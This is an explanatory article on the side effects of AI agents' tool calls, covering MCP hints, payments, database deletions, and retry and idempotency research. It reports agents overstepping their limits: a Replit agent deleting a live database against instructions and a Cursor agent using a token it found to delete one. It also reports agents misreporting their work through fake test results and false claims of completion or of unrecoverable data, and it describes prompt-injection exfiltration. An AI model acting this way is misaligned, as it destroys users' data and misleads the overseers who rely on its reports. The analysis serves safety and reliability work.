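The labels restore some of the guarantees of purity. A program in EffectWorld shortens sequences of calls by dropping a second read if nothing has changed since the first, or a pure call whose answer is already available. It never drops a write or a destructive call, though it may combine several into one. It accepts a shorter sequence only if replaying it from the same starting state leads to the same final state as the original. On the familiar office tasks, this reduced the average number of calls from 4.52 to 2.11. In a real office, a colleague could move a meeting between two reads, so the second read might be worth making.

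The main experiment tested whether small models could learn the rules. Kovalenko and Redchych generated tasks for an office assistant with 18 tools, covering contacts, a calendar, email and a to-do list. A scripted user answered the agent's questions. A checking program then replayed the agent's calls in a fresh copy of the simulated office. To pass, the agent had to reach the goal, report the right facts and change nothing else. It also had to get confirmation before destructive calls, avoid repeating writes that weren't idempotent, and read a record before changing it.

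They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on nearly 6,000 correct runs from the simulated office and about 15,000 public examples of tool use.

| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 498 office tasks of familiar kinds | 53% | 99% |
| 775 harder office tasks, with extra tools and some new kinds of task | 52% | 81% |
| 547 tasks in an online shop with unfamiliar tools | 74% | 83% |

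The result for the harder tasks is less impressive than it looks, because almost all the improvement was on familiar kinds of task. These tasks included nine familiar kinds and eight new ones. Average success rose from 46% to nearly 100% on the familiar kinds, but only from 57% to between 58% and 60% on the new ones, depending on the training data. When two contacts had the same first name, the trained model never asked which one the user meant.

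Careful behaviour transferred even less well to new tools. On the familiar office tasks, the untrained model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and training eliminated them. In the online shop, the untrained model made 7, while the trained versions in the main comparison made 24 and 37. The trained versions often paid without asking, and one placed the order again when the user complained about the wording of an answer.

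Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had linked asking for confirmation to particular tool names. It had received each tool's name, description and inputs, but not the labels. They trained another version with the labels in the descriptions and some of the tools renamed. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

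The models had at most four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading ones, and most tasks needed only about two calls. The scripted user also confirmed any proposal it recognised, even one about the wrong person. The results don't show how often a leading model would pay without asking, but they suggest that a shop shouldn't rely on training alone to prevent it. A harness could use the same labels to block every unconfirmed payment, whatever the model had learned about its tools.

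### The four MCP hints

The labels a harness receives are usually the MCP hints. Model Context Protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, defines them as follows.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect on the environment | False |
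| `openWorldHint` | The tool can deal with an unpredictable range of outside things, as a web search does | True |

A harness might run a read-only tool without asking, warn the user before running a destructive one, and retry an idempotent one after a failure. It might also check the results of an open-world tool for hidden instructions. According to Model Context Protocol, many servers provide no hints about their tools, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

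The hints are advisory because the server's programmers write them and the protocol doesn't check them. Koka's compiler can examine a function's code, but the code behind an MCP tool often runs on another company's computer. A server could label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. When the project was considering the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a harness could use information it couldn't trust. The project kept the hints but set no rule for how far to rely on them, so a harness can rely on some servers' hints more than others'. The shop could rely on the hints for tools its own programmers had written, but not for tools from a server it had just found online.

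A hint can mislead even when the programmer sets it honestly. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additions, and sending an email adds a message, so a programmer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false. EffectWorld, however, gives the same action its most serious label. MCP also has no separate label for pure tools. A calculator and a tool that searches an inbox are both read-only, but only the calculator's results are safe to store indefinitely. The hints also don't list which records a tool affects. A census of 98,291 tools, cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, found the hints too coarse to describe what a call does.

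A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. Searching email is fairly harmless if the agent can only report to its user. If the agent can also send messages, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it find private information and send it out. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee against this, because a hint can't stop a tool from sending data.

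## Files, messages, payments and service calls

In the refund run, the agent returned €40 to a card, added a line to a log file and sent an email. If the employee then asked it to fix the fault behind the double charge, it would also have to change the program running on the shop's server. Most of what agents change falls into four kinds: files, messages, payments, and the records and settings of other services. The model writes a tool call each time, but what happens afterwards differs a great deal.

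| Side effect | What the model writes | What carries it out | Where the change ends up | Who else can see it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File change | A file name and new text, or a command | The harness and the operating system | A disk | Anyone who shares the folder | Anyone with an earlier copy |
| Message | An address and a text | A mail or chat service | The sender's and the recipient's accounts | The recipient, and anyone they show it to | Usually nobody, once someone has read it |
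| Payment | An amount, a payee and a reference to a card or account | A payment company, a card network and banks | The records of all these companies | The payee and the companies involved | The payee, through a refund, or a bank, through a dispute |
| Service call | An operation and the record it applies to | The service's own computers | The service's database or settings | The service's other users | The user or the service's operator, if an earlier version still exists |

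A refund is also a call to a service, but payments have their own rules for reversing mistakes.

### Files

An agent usually changes files with an editing tool or with a command:

```
edit_file("prices.py", old="TAX = 0.20", new="TAX = 0.21")
run_command("rm -r old_invoices")
```

For the edit, the harness opens the file, replaces the old text with the new text and saves it. The call contains both versions, so anyone with a record of it can swap them back. The harness passes the command to the operating system, which deletes the folder `old_invoices` and everything in it. The call doesn't include the folder's contents, and on most systems `rm` bypasses the recycle bin.

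A command's effect can also depend on the state of the computer. In `rm -r $FOLDER/*`, `$FOLDER` stands for a folder name that an earlier step should have filled in. If that step failed and the name is empty, the command becomes `rm -r /*`, which deletes everything on the disk that the user's account is allowed to delete. An employee who reads the command before approving it can't tell from the text whether the name is empty.

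A change to a file stays on one computer unless something copies it. If its folder is synchronised with an online drive, a deletion can reach colleagues' computers within seconds. Programmers can restore earlier versions of code from version control, but only if somebody saved the work there before the agent changed it.

An agent can do serious damage while carrying out a small task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent running on Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Renumbering can involve deletion because programs often change a document by writing a new copy and removing the old one. The work is lost if the new copy is missing or faulty when the old one is removed.

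Interrupting an agent helps less when the agent acts quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports another case, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

### Messages

To send a message, the harness passes the text and address the model wrote to a mail or chat service. The service keeps one copy in the sender's account and delivers another to the recipient's, which may be with a different company. Deleting the sender's copy doesn't affect the recipient's. Some chat services let a sender delete a message for everyone, and some mail services wait a few seconds before sending so that the sender can undo it, but neither helps once the recipient has read the message.

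The recipient of an agent's message usually sees the user's name and may not be able to tell that an agent wrote the text. If the shop's agent tells a customer that a replacement is on its way, the customer will reasonably take that as the shop's promise. If that is wrong, a second email can correct it, but by then the customer may have cancelled an order elsewhere.

Messages can also disclose things the user wanted to keep private. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer the home address of a man selling something on Facebook Marketplace, and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. Cancelling the pickup might have kept the buyer away, but the buyer would still have had the address. The problem was that the seller didn't know about the message, which a filter for abusive or fraudulent text would probably have let through because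 sellers often give buyers an address.

Publishing sends a message to an unknown number of people. Sanity, a company that makes software for managing website content, logged 1.46 million tool calls by agents between September 2025 and April 2026. Aghajani, Melvær and Requena explain in *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them* that each tool has an optional field in which the model can state the purpose of a call. One stated purpose was to publish 20 blog posts imported from another system. Another was to hide an article from search engines again, because an incomplete update might have exposed template text. An agent can take a published page down at once, but search engines and readers may already have copies.

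### Payments

The shop's refund needed only a tool call and the shop's secret key, because the shop was returning money from its own account. A purchase is harder because the merchant and the bank have to establish that a customer wanted to buy this item at this price, even though the request came from a program. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (**AP2**) in September 2025 to deal with this problem.

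AP2 relies on **mandates**, which are digitally signed records of what somebody agreed to. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can use it to check who signed a record and whether the record has changed since. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to buy a label printer. In the first version of AP2, a purchase with the owner present goes roughly like this:

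1. The agent finds a printer and asks the merchant for a cart. The merchant returns one that lists the item, the price and the refund terms, and signs it to commit to them.
2. A **credentials provider**, such as a digital wallet, offers the owner's payment methods. The agent receives a token that stands in for the card, so the card number doesn't have to enter the context.
3. The owner's device shows the final cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The owner approves it and the device signs it, which produces a **cart mandate**.
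4. The merchant's payment processor sends the charge to the card network and the owner's bank. A separate **payment mandate** informs them that an agent took part and whether the owner was present.
5. The bank approves the charge, declines it or asks the owner for another confirmation. If it approves, the merchant issues a receipt and sends the printer.

The model still only writes requests, and nothing it writes can produce the owner's signature. If a prompt injection made it try to order ten printers, the order would fail at the third step unless the owner approved the cart without reading it.

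An owner who wants the agent to buy while nobody is watching signs an **intent mandate** in advance. The mandate describes the purchase in ordinary words and can restrict the merchants, require that the item be refundable and set an expiry date. The agent has to choose a cart that fits this description and these limits. An intent mandate is therefore much closer to an ordinary instruction and has the same gaps. If it allows "a label printer that works with our labels", the agent may buy one that takes labels of the right width but the wrong type.

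When a bank approves a card payment, it reserves the money. The merchant collects it later, often when the goods ship. Before collecting it, the merchant can cancel the payment, and the bank releases the money. Afterward, the merchant has to send a refund, a new payment in the opposite direction that may take several days. The refund compensates for the charge but doesn't erase it, since both remain in the records.

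If the merchant refuses, the owner can dispute the charge through the bank, typically within a few months. The bank asks the merchant for evidence and may take the money back. A signed cart makes some disputes simple because it shows whether the merchant sent the item the owner approved. It is less helpful if the owner approved the wrong printer on the agent's recommendation. With an intent mandate, the dispute may be about what the owner's words meant. Who bears the loss then depends on card rules and the law as well as the signatures.

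Cryptocurrency has no bank or card network to hear a dispute, so once a transfer is final, the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a trend towards tools that let agents make such transfers directly. It also found that the number of public MCP servers that could carry out payments of any kind rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public MCP tools rose 36-fold over about the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as MCP tools overall.

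### Databases, deployments and access rights

For other services, the harness sends a request that names an operation and includes a **token**, a long password for programs. If the token is valid and allows the operation, the service carries it out. The service has no information about why the agent made the request.

In a database, a program can group changes into a **transaction**, which takes effect completely or not at all. The program can cancel the whole group until it commits the transaction. After that, restoring the old data requires a backup or some other record. A small omission in a command can delete a lot of data. In SQL, a common language for databases, `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` removes one order, while `DELETE FROM orders` removes all of them.

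A **deployment** replaces the program that customers are using. The operator can often switch back to the previous version within minutes, but that doesn't undo what the new version did. If the shop's agent deployed a version with the wrong tax rate and the operator switched back an hour later, the orders from that hour would still have the wrong price.

Changes to **access rights** include adding a user, creating a token and making a private folder public. These are usually easy to reverse, since an administrator can remove the user or make the folder private again. But anyone who had access in the meantime may have copied the contents, and the administrator may not know whether they did.

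In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community run by the investor Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and after repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

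The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, recoverable data would have stayed lost. The model's statement about recovery could be only as reliable as the information in its context. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

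More is known about how a database was deleted in April 2026, because the company hosting it published its own account. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in **staging**, a test copy of the system. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

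The agent found a Railway token in a file on the user's computer and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request for the disk that held the live database. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's API treated this like any other authenticated request. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but this one covered the user's whole account. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's design made the broad token the easiest to create.

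Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the disk immediately. This also deleted the backups, at least as far as the customer could see.

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the backups were gone and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. It has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

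Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server instead, because its tokens expire quickly and its fixed list of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The fixed list does limit what an agent can do through that server, but the claim is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. If it can also run commands, it can look for another token on the disk, as this one did.

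A harness that asked for approval before running any tool named `delete_database` wouldn't have helped PocketOS either, because the agent sent the request through a general tool for running commands. The accident began when the agent read a file, which looks harmless.

### Reading has effects too

A read can give an agent access it didn't have before, as reading the token did. It can also affect people and services outside the agent, even if the tool is labeled read-only.

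Every web request discloses something to whoever receives it. If the shop's agent searches the web for a customer's name along with the words "chargeback fraud", the search company receives both. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent open a web address that ends in the customer's card details. The agent only reads a page, but the attacker's server records the full address, including the card details.

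Reads can also disclose information to the wrong user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports risk scores from 1 to 10 that Claude gave to groups of similar actions in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. Retrieving and showing patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. The read scored higher, presumably because people can't take back medical information once somebody has seen it.

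*Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse sent a Meta employee a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but not from software that can read it on one of them. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) reports that employees also worried Muse might be mixing up conversations from different accounts. If it was, even an accurate summary sent to one person would reveal another person's messages.

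Services also limit how many requests they accept. Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026), a page of statistics from a company that connects agents to other software, reports that Slack and Reddit throttled 20–30% of agents' calls, meaning they delayed or refused them because there had been too many. If the shop's agent uses up the allowance by searching old messages, another of the shop's programs may be unable to send an urgent message.

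Some reads cost money directly. In one of Composio's products, the two paid tools that agents used most were both for web data and search. If the shop's inbox agent, which runs every 30 minutes, made five searches per run at one cent each, it would spend €876 a year on searches, even if no urgent message ever arrived.

An agent may also change something by reading it. Many mail programs mark a message as read when it is opened. If the inbox agent opens an urgent complaint and wrongly decides it can wait, the employee may overlook the complaint because it no longer appears as new. On some websites, opening a link is enough to confirm a subscription or cancel a booking, so an agent that opens every link in an email just to read the pages may do either one unintentionally.

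By the definition used here, using up a quota or changing an "unread" mark is a side effect. Very few tools that contact another company have no side effects. Most of these effects are too small to matter, and a weather lookup doesn't need to be treated like a refund. But "read-only" only describes what a tool is for, so a reviewer still has to ask who receives the request and who will see the result.

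### How much of an agent's work changes anything?

People often say that agents, unlike chatbots, act mainly through side effects. Some evidence is now available to test this, but each source counts something different. *How are AI agents used?* classified public MCP tools and tracked how often developers downloaded them. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, and Composio have published figures from their own logs. Anthropic's sample covers 998,481 tool calls on its public API.

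| What is counted | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer | *How are AI agents used?* | 36% can act |
| Downloads of tools | *How are AI agents used?* | 65% are of tools that can act |
| Calls to one company's server | Atlassian | Nearly a third write something |
| Requests to many apps | Composio | About 7% create, update or delete something |
| Calls by Claude through the public API | Anthropic | 0.8% appear irreversible |

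The UK study found 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into perception tools that gather information, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something external. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning also labelled samples, and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. AISI's blog post about the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24% in a chart caption, but the paper gives 27% in its abstract, results and conclusion. Several other numbers also differ slightly, such as the share of tools for business and finance, which is 18% in the paper and 14% in the post. The post probably used an earlier version of the data, so 27% is the better figure, though the trend is almost the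 same with either.

The rise is harder to interpret because the study measures downloads rather than calls. Developers download whole servers, and the study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has seven tools for clicking and typing in a browser and three for reading pages, a hundred downloads would count as 700 uses of action tools and 300 uses of perception tools, even if every agent only read pages. Tools for browsers and for controlling computers accounted for most of the rise.

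A few products also dominate the figures. In one of the two software registries the study used, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads. The study could match only about a fifth of servers to download data, and it left out servers that companies host themselves. Atlassian hosts its own server, so the study wouldn't count the millions of calls it receives.

The study's "action" category is also broad and includes logging in and running code. A command-line tool therefore counts as an action tool even if the agent only uses it to list the files in a folder. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly want agents to be able to change things, but they don't measure how often agents do so.

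Counting the available tools gives an even less direct answer. The AI company Cohere (2026) collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public server listings in May 2026, and says its count measures what developers have made available rather than what anyone uses.

Service logs come closer to measuring what agents do, because they count calls. Atlassian reports more than five million tool calls every working day, which would include well over a million writes, such as creating tasks, changing their status and recording decisions. On a page updated in November 2026, Composio reports that 93% of requests over seven days were reads, 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something. Both companies sell connections for agents, and neither gives enough detail for others to check its numbers.

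Part of the difference between them comes from the kind of work. Composio gives the number of reads for each write by type of job:

| Job | Reads per write | Share of requests that write |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 1.8 | 36% |
| Documents and files | 5 | 17% |
| Code | 6 | 14% |
| Commerce and finance | 7 | 13% |
| Tasks | 22 | 4% |
| Email | 44 | 2% |
| Calendars | 108 | 1% |

Composio's share for customer support is close to Atlassian's figure, but Jira is mainly for managing tasks, and Composio's share for tasks is only 4%. The companies may divide the work into calls differently. Composio counts each request to an app, so an agent that pages through a long list makes many reads. Atlassian's server returns related documents along with the item the agent asked for, so one call may replace several. Two services could therefore report very different shares for agents that made the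 same changes.

These ratios also show how much an agent has to find out before it changes something. To book one meeting, it may check two weeks of eight people's calendars. A coding agent may read dozens of files to change one line. In both cases, the write is the reason for the run. Other runs only answer a question and contain no writes. The logs combine both kinds of run, so a figure of 93% can't show which kind is more common.

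Anthropic's 0.8% covers only actions that Claude judged irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so most file edits and database updates wouldn't count. Claude made these judgements from the context of each call and couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one. Trading cryptocurrency for profit received an average risk score of only 2.2, and Anthropic couldn't establish whether the trades took place. Long tasks with many calls also carry more weight, especially coding, which made up nearly half the sample.

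Irreversible calls can be a small share of all calls and still occur in a large share of runs. If an agent reads 124 documents and then emails a customer, only one of its 125 calls (0.8%) is irreversible, but every run of that kind ends with an email that can't be unsent. In the refund run, one of the four tool calls was an email, so the share was 25%. Neither percentage reflects what was in the email.

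The counts also don't measure how serious an action is. The UK study tried to estimate this by linking tools to occupations and using a US survey in which workers rated the effects of their decisions. It linked most action tools to medium-stakes occupations, such as system administration, although finance had more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would suggest. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually supported the less risky parts of the work. Medical tools could process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. Occupation is only a rough guide to seriousness, however, because system administration includes both restarting a test server and deleting a live database.

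If "mainly" refers to the number of calls, the claim is wrong for both service logs, where reads outnumber writes by about two to one and thirteen to one. The claim is right about how an agent changes things by itself, since it has no other way to do so. An agent can spend almost all its calls on reading and still have its most important effect through a single write, and that write matters more than the average when deciding how closely to supervise the agent.

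### When a person acts on the answer

Someone could object that this gives side effects too much importance, because a research agent that only reads can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. If it recommends a bad investment and someone follows the advice, they lose the same money as if the agent had placed the order itself.

An incident at Meta supports the objection. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent gave its answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, and for more than two hours this exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

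The agent's unapproved answer was itself a side effect, but a person exposed the data. The data would still have been exposed if the agent had given the same advice privately to the colleague and the colleague had passed it on, so removing the agent's ability to post would not have fixed the underlying problem.

The same is true of pure functions, since a wrong price from `add_tax` does harm once the shop charges it. Purity doesn't guarantee that the result is correct or that people will use it well.

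In practice, though, until somebody acts on a wrong answer, it can be corrected without undoing anything, and the person who receives it can check it, ask someone else or ignore it. How well this protects them depends on the person. An experienced engineer with an hour to spare may notice bad advice that a tired one would follow. A harness can block every call to `refund_charge`, but it can't reliably recognise which sentence in a report will lead someone to make a mistake.

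The difference disappears if no person is involved. Suppose the shop has a read-only agent that reports competitors' prices every night, and an ordinary program that reads the report and sets the shop's prices to match. The agent has no tool for changing prices, and its report is only text. But if it misreads €89.00 as €8.90, the shop will be selling that product for €8.90 by morning.

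## Retrying an action whose result is unknown

If a program calls `add_tax(50)` and gets no answer, it can call the function again. Retrying a payment is riskier because the payment company may already have taken the money. Suppose the shop's agent asks the company to charge a customer €60, and after 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and adds "timeout" to the context. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay €120, but if it doesn't, the shop may never receive the money.

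### What a timeout can hide

A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes five things that may have happened to the request.

| Hidden outcome | What happened | What the agent sees | What a second request does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | The request never reached the company | Timeout | The customer pays €60, as intended |
| Done | The company took €60, but its confirmation got lost | Timeout | The customer pays €120 |
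| Still in flight | The request is in a queue, and the company will take €60 later | Timeout | The customer pays €120 once both requests go through |
| Half done | The company charged five customers in a batch of ten, then stopped | Timeout | Five customers pay twice |
| Done twice | The network delivered the request twice | Success | Nothing prompts one, but the customer has already paid €120 |

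A server error is just as ambiguous, because a service can fail after it has done the work.

The agent can check the list of charges and pay again only if the charge is missing. This works if the confirmation got lost and the list is up to date. It fails if the original request hasn't been processed yet, because the list is accurate when the agent reads it but the charge appears afterwards. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a query's accuracy from its finality, which is whether its answer rules out a later change.

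### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem unless the time a request can stay in flight has a known limit. The proof compares an "absent" world, where the company never receives the request, with a "late" world, where the charge goes through at a time δ after the timeout. Let λ be the delay before a new charge appears in the list, and let T be the longest the agent takes to complete the payment in the absent world.

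1. In the absent world, the agent can complete the payment only by sending it again, so it does this within T of the timeout.
2. In the late world, the original charge doesn't appear in the list until δ + λ after the timeout. Until then, the agent sees exactly what it would see in the absent world.
3. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has the same information in both worlds when it decides to retry. It therefore retries in the late world too.
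4. The original charge then goes through, and the customer pays twice.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons, so it also applies to more intelligent models. If an agent checks for ten minutes before paying again, a request that is delayed for much longer will still cause a double charge. Retrying at random doesn't help either, because the agent can't tell a lost request from a late one. If it retries 30% of lost requests, it will also retry 30% of late ones. It could avoid duplicates by never retrying, but then the bill would remain unpaid whenever a request was lost.

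But suppose the company guarantees that no charge goes through more than two minutes after a timeout, and that its list is at most one minute out of date. The agent can then wait three minutes, check the list and safely retry if the charge isn't there. Li notes that few APIs document such limits.

### How an idempotency key prevents a second charge

An **idempotency key** is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. It can make a retry safe even without a time limit. In the timeline below, the first request spends two minutes in a queue. The last column shows what happens if both requests carry the key `order-881`.

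| Time | Event | Without a key | With the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests a €60 charge | The request enters a queue | The request enters a queue |
| 10:00:30 | The harness stops waiting | Result unknown | Result unknown |
| 10:00:40 | The agent lists the charges | No charge | No charge |
| 10:00:45 | The agent sends the request again | The company takes €60 | The company takes €60 and records the key |
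| 10:02:00 | The first request leaves the queue | The company takes another €60 | The company recognises the key and takes nothing |
| Total | | €120 | €60 |

Li shows that if the agent repeats the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation, the action happens exactly once in all five cases. The agent therefore didn't need to check the list or know which request would arrive first. The retries make sure the action happens, and the service prevents it from happening more than once. For a batch, the service also has to resume where it stopped.

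*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that an idempotency key protects against a duplicate only if the original request and the retry carry the same key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment company rejects a repeat whose details have changed and may delete a key after 24 hours. Once the key is deleted, Stripe treats a repeat as a new request, so an agent that resumed an unfinished task two days later could charge the customer again. Stripe also saves the first result and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a server error, so retrying with the same key after a saved error can't complete the payment.

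Stripe suggests using a random key, which the harness must save before sending the request so that it can retry with the same key after a crash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead calculates the key from the agent, the action, its details and the current period of time. If the harness recalculated the key for a retry in the next period, the key would be different and wouldn't prevent a duplicate. Two intentional, identical purchases in the same period would have the same key, so the service would carry out only one. Using an order number as the key avoids both problems, as long as each order needs only one payment.

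Having the harness manage keys is safer than letting the model choose them. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with an unrelated one. When the unrelated key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test used only four simulated tasks, and all three models had reasoning turned off, so the result is a reason to be careful about wording but doesn't show how often this error happens.

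### The LIMBO experiment

To measure what agents do in these situations, Li built LIMBO, a simulated company with billing, email, social media, support tickets, a database and software deployment. The agents did jobs such as billing several customers or announcing a new product version. In most runs, one of the services produced a fault, and the agent received only the reply that a real service might give. A program then checked a hidden record of every change. If an agent charged a customer twice and refunded one charge, the program still counted a duplicate.

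The experiment covered 25,930 runs and nine models. All nine ran in a simple loop, and some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table shows the share of simple-loop runs that had a duplicate. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
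| The service reported an error after doing the work | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well on lost confirmations because they nearly always checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. The same approach failed when the request was still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent first sent it, and the agent reported the task as complete. Given the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked a simulated operator for help instead of publishing again.

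The agents' waits didn't help much. In 123 of the in-flight runs, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. In the mail service, for example, a delayed email went out 90 seconds after the request and the Sent folder was up to two minutes out of date, so the email might not appear there for 210 seconds. An agent that read about the two-minute lag and waited two minutes could still find nothing.

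A misleading check led to more duplicate actions than no check. When a service had no way to look up past actions, frontier agents usually asked the operator, and 13% of runs in which the action took effect despite a fault ended with a duplicate. When agents could look up past actions, 28% of such runs ended with a duplicate if the list was current and 31% if it lagged.

Li then changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Across four models, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault. In the in-flight cases, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key, for example by adding `-retry1`.

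Waiting a long time before checking worked less well than using keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got the right result in 84% of runs, and runs took nearly 50 minutes on average. When every action accepted a key and the harness attached one, 94% of runs got the right result, and the average run took a minute and a half.

The agents' reports were unreliable too. In 90% of the main experiment's 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also left the part of the report for uncertain results empty. An employee who read only the report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

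These percentages apply only to runs where LIMBO caused a fault, and they don't measure how often real services lose or delay requests. If one real request in 10,000 were still in flight after a timeout, a 56% duplicate rate in those cases would mean about one duplicate in 18,000 requests. Most of the duplicates in these runs were probably emails, posts, tickets and deployments rather than charges, because billing accepted keys from the start.

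Other features of the test made the agents look better than they might in an office. Each task told the agent to do everything exactly once, and without that instruction, the duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models tested. The simulated operator also knew the true result of every failed request. The estimates for individual models are uncertain because the test had only 12 types of task. GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate for in-flight requests, for example, was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 42%. Li's proof doesn't depend on the design of the test.

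Idempotency keys can also be much less effective. In *UndoBench* (2026), another test with deliberate faults, adding idempotency reduced the duplicate rate only from 53.3% to 45.4%. A key works only where the service enforces it, so the tools in each test may explain part of the difference in results.

Some agents instead do too little after an unclear reply. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on tasks where an action returned an ambiguous status. When the action had in fact happened, the agents completed 67 of 180 tasks, about the same as the 70 they completed without the ambiguity. When it had not happened, they completed only 14. In 235 of the 310 runs where the agent received the ambiguous reply, it did not successfully check the result or retry the action. A test that counted only duplicate actions would miss this failure.

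### Eight ways that successful calls can add up to a failure

Even when every result is known, the combined effects of a run can be wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Each booking is within the budget and both succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The agent calls off the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses €900.

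Here, the agent could have avoided the loss by adding up the prices before booking. It could also have kept the flight and looked for a hotel costing €600 or less. It could have done neither if booking were the only way to learn the prices.

Trofimov and Novikov call the surviving flight an "uncompensated residue", one of eight anomalies they identify.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would be needed to rule it out |
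|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended payment happens twice | A service that recognises repeated requests |
| Missing effect | The agent confirms an order although the payment never happened | A reliable answer about whether the payment happened; for several linked actions, a way to complete all or none |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the customer paid | The same reliable answer before the refund |
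| Uncompensated residue | The agent calls off a trip, but the flight remains booked | A way to reverse the booking or prevent it from becoming final |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before a manager has approved it | A preview, or a temporary hold |
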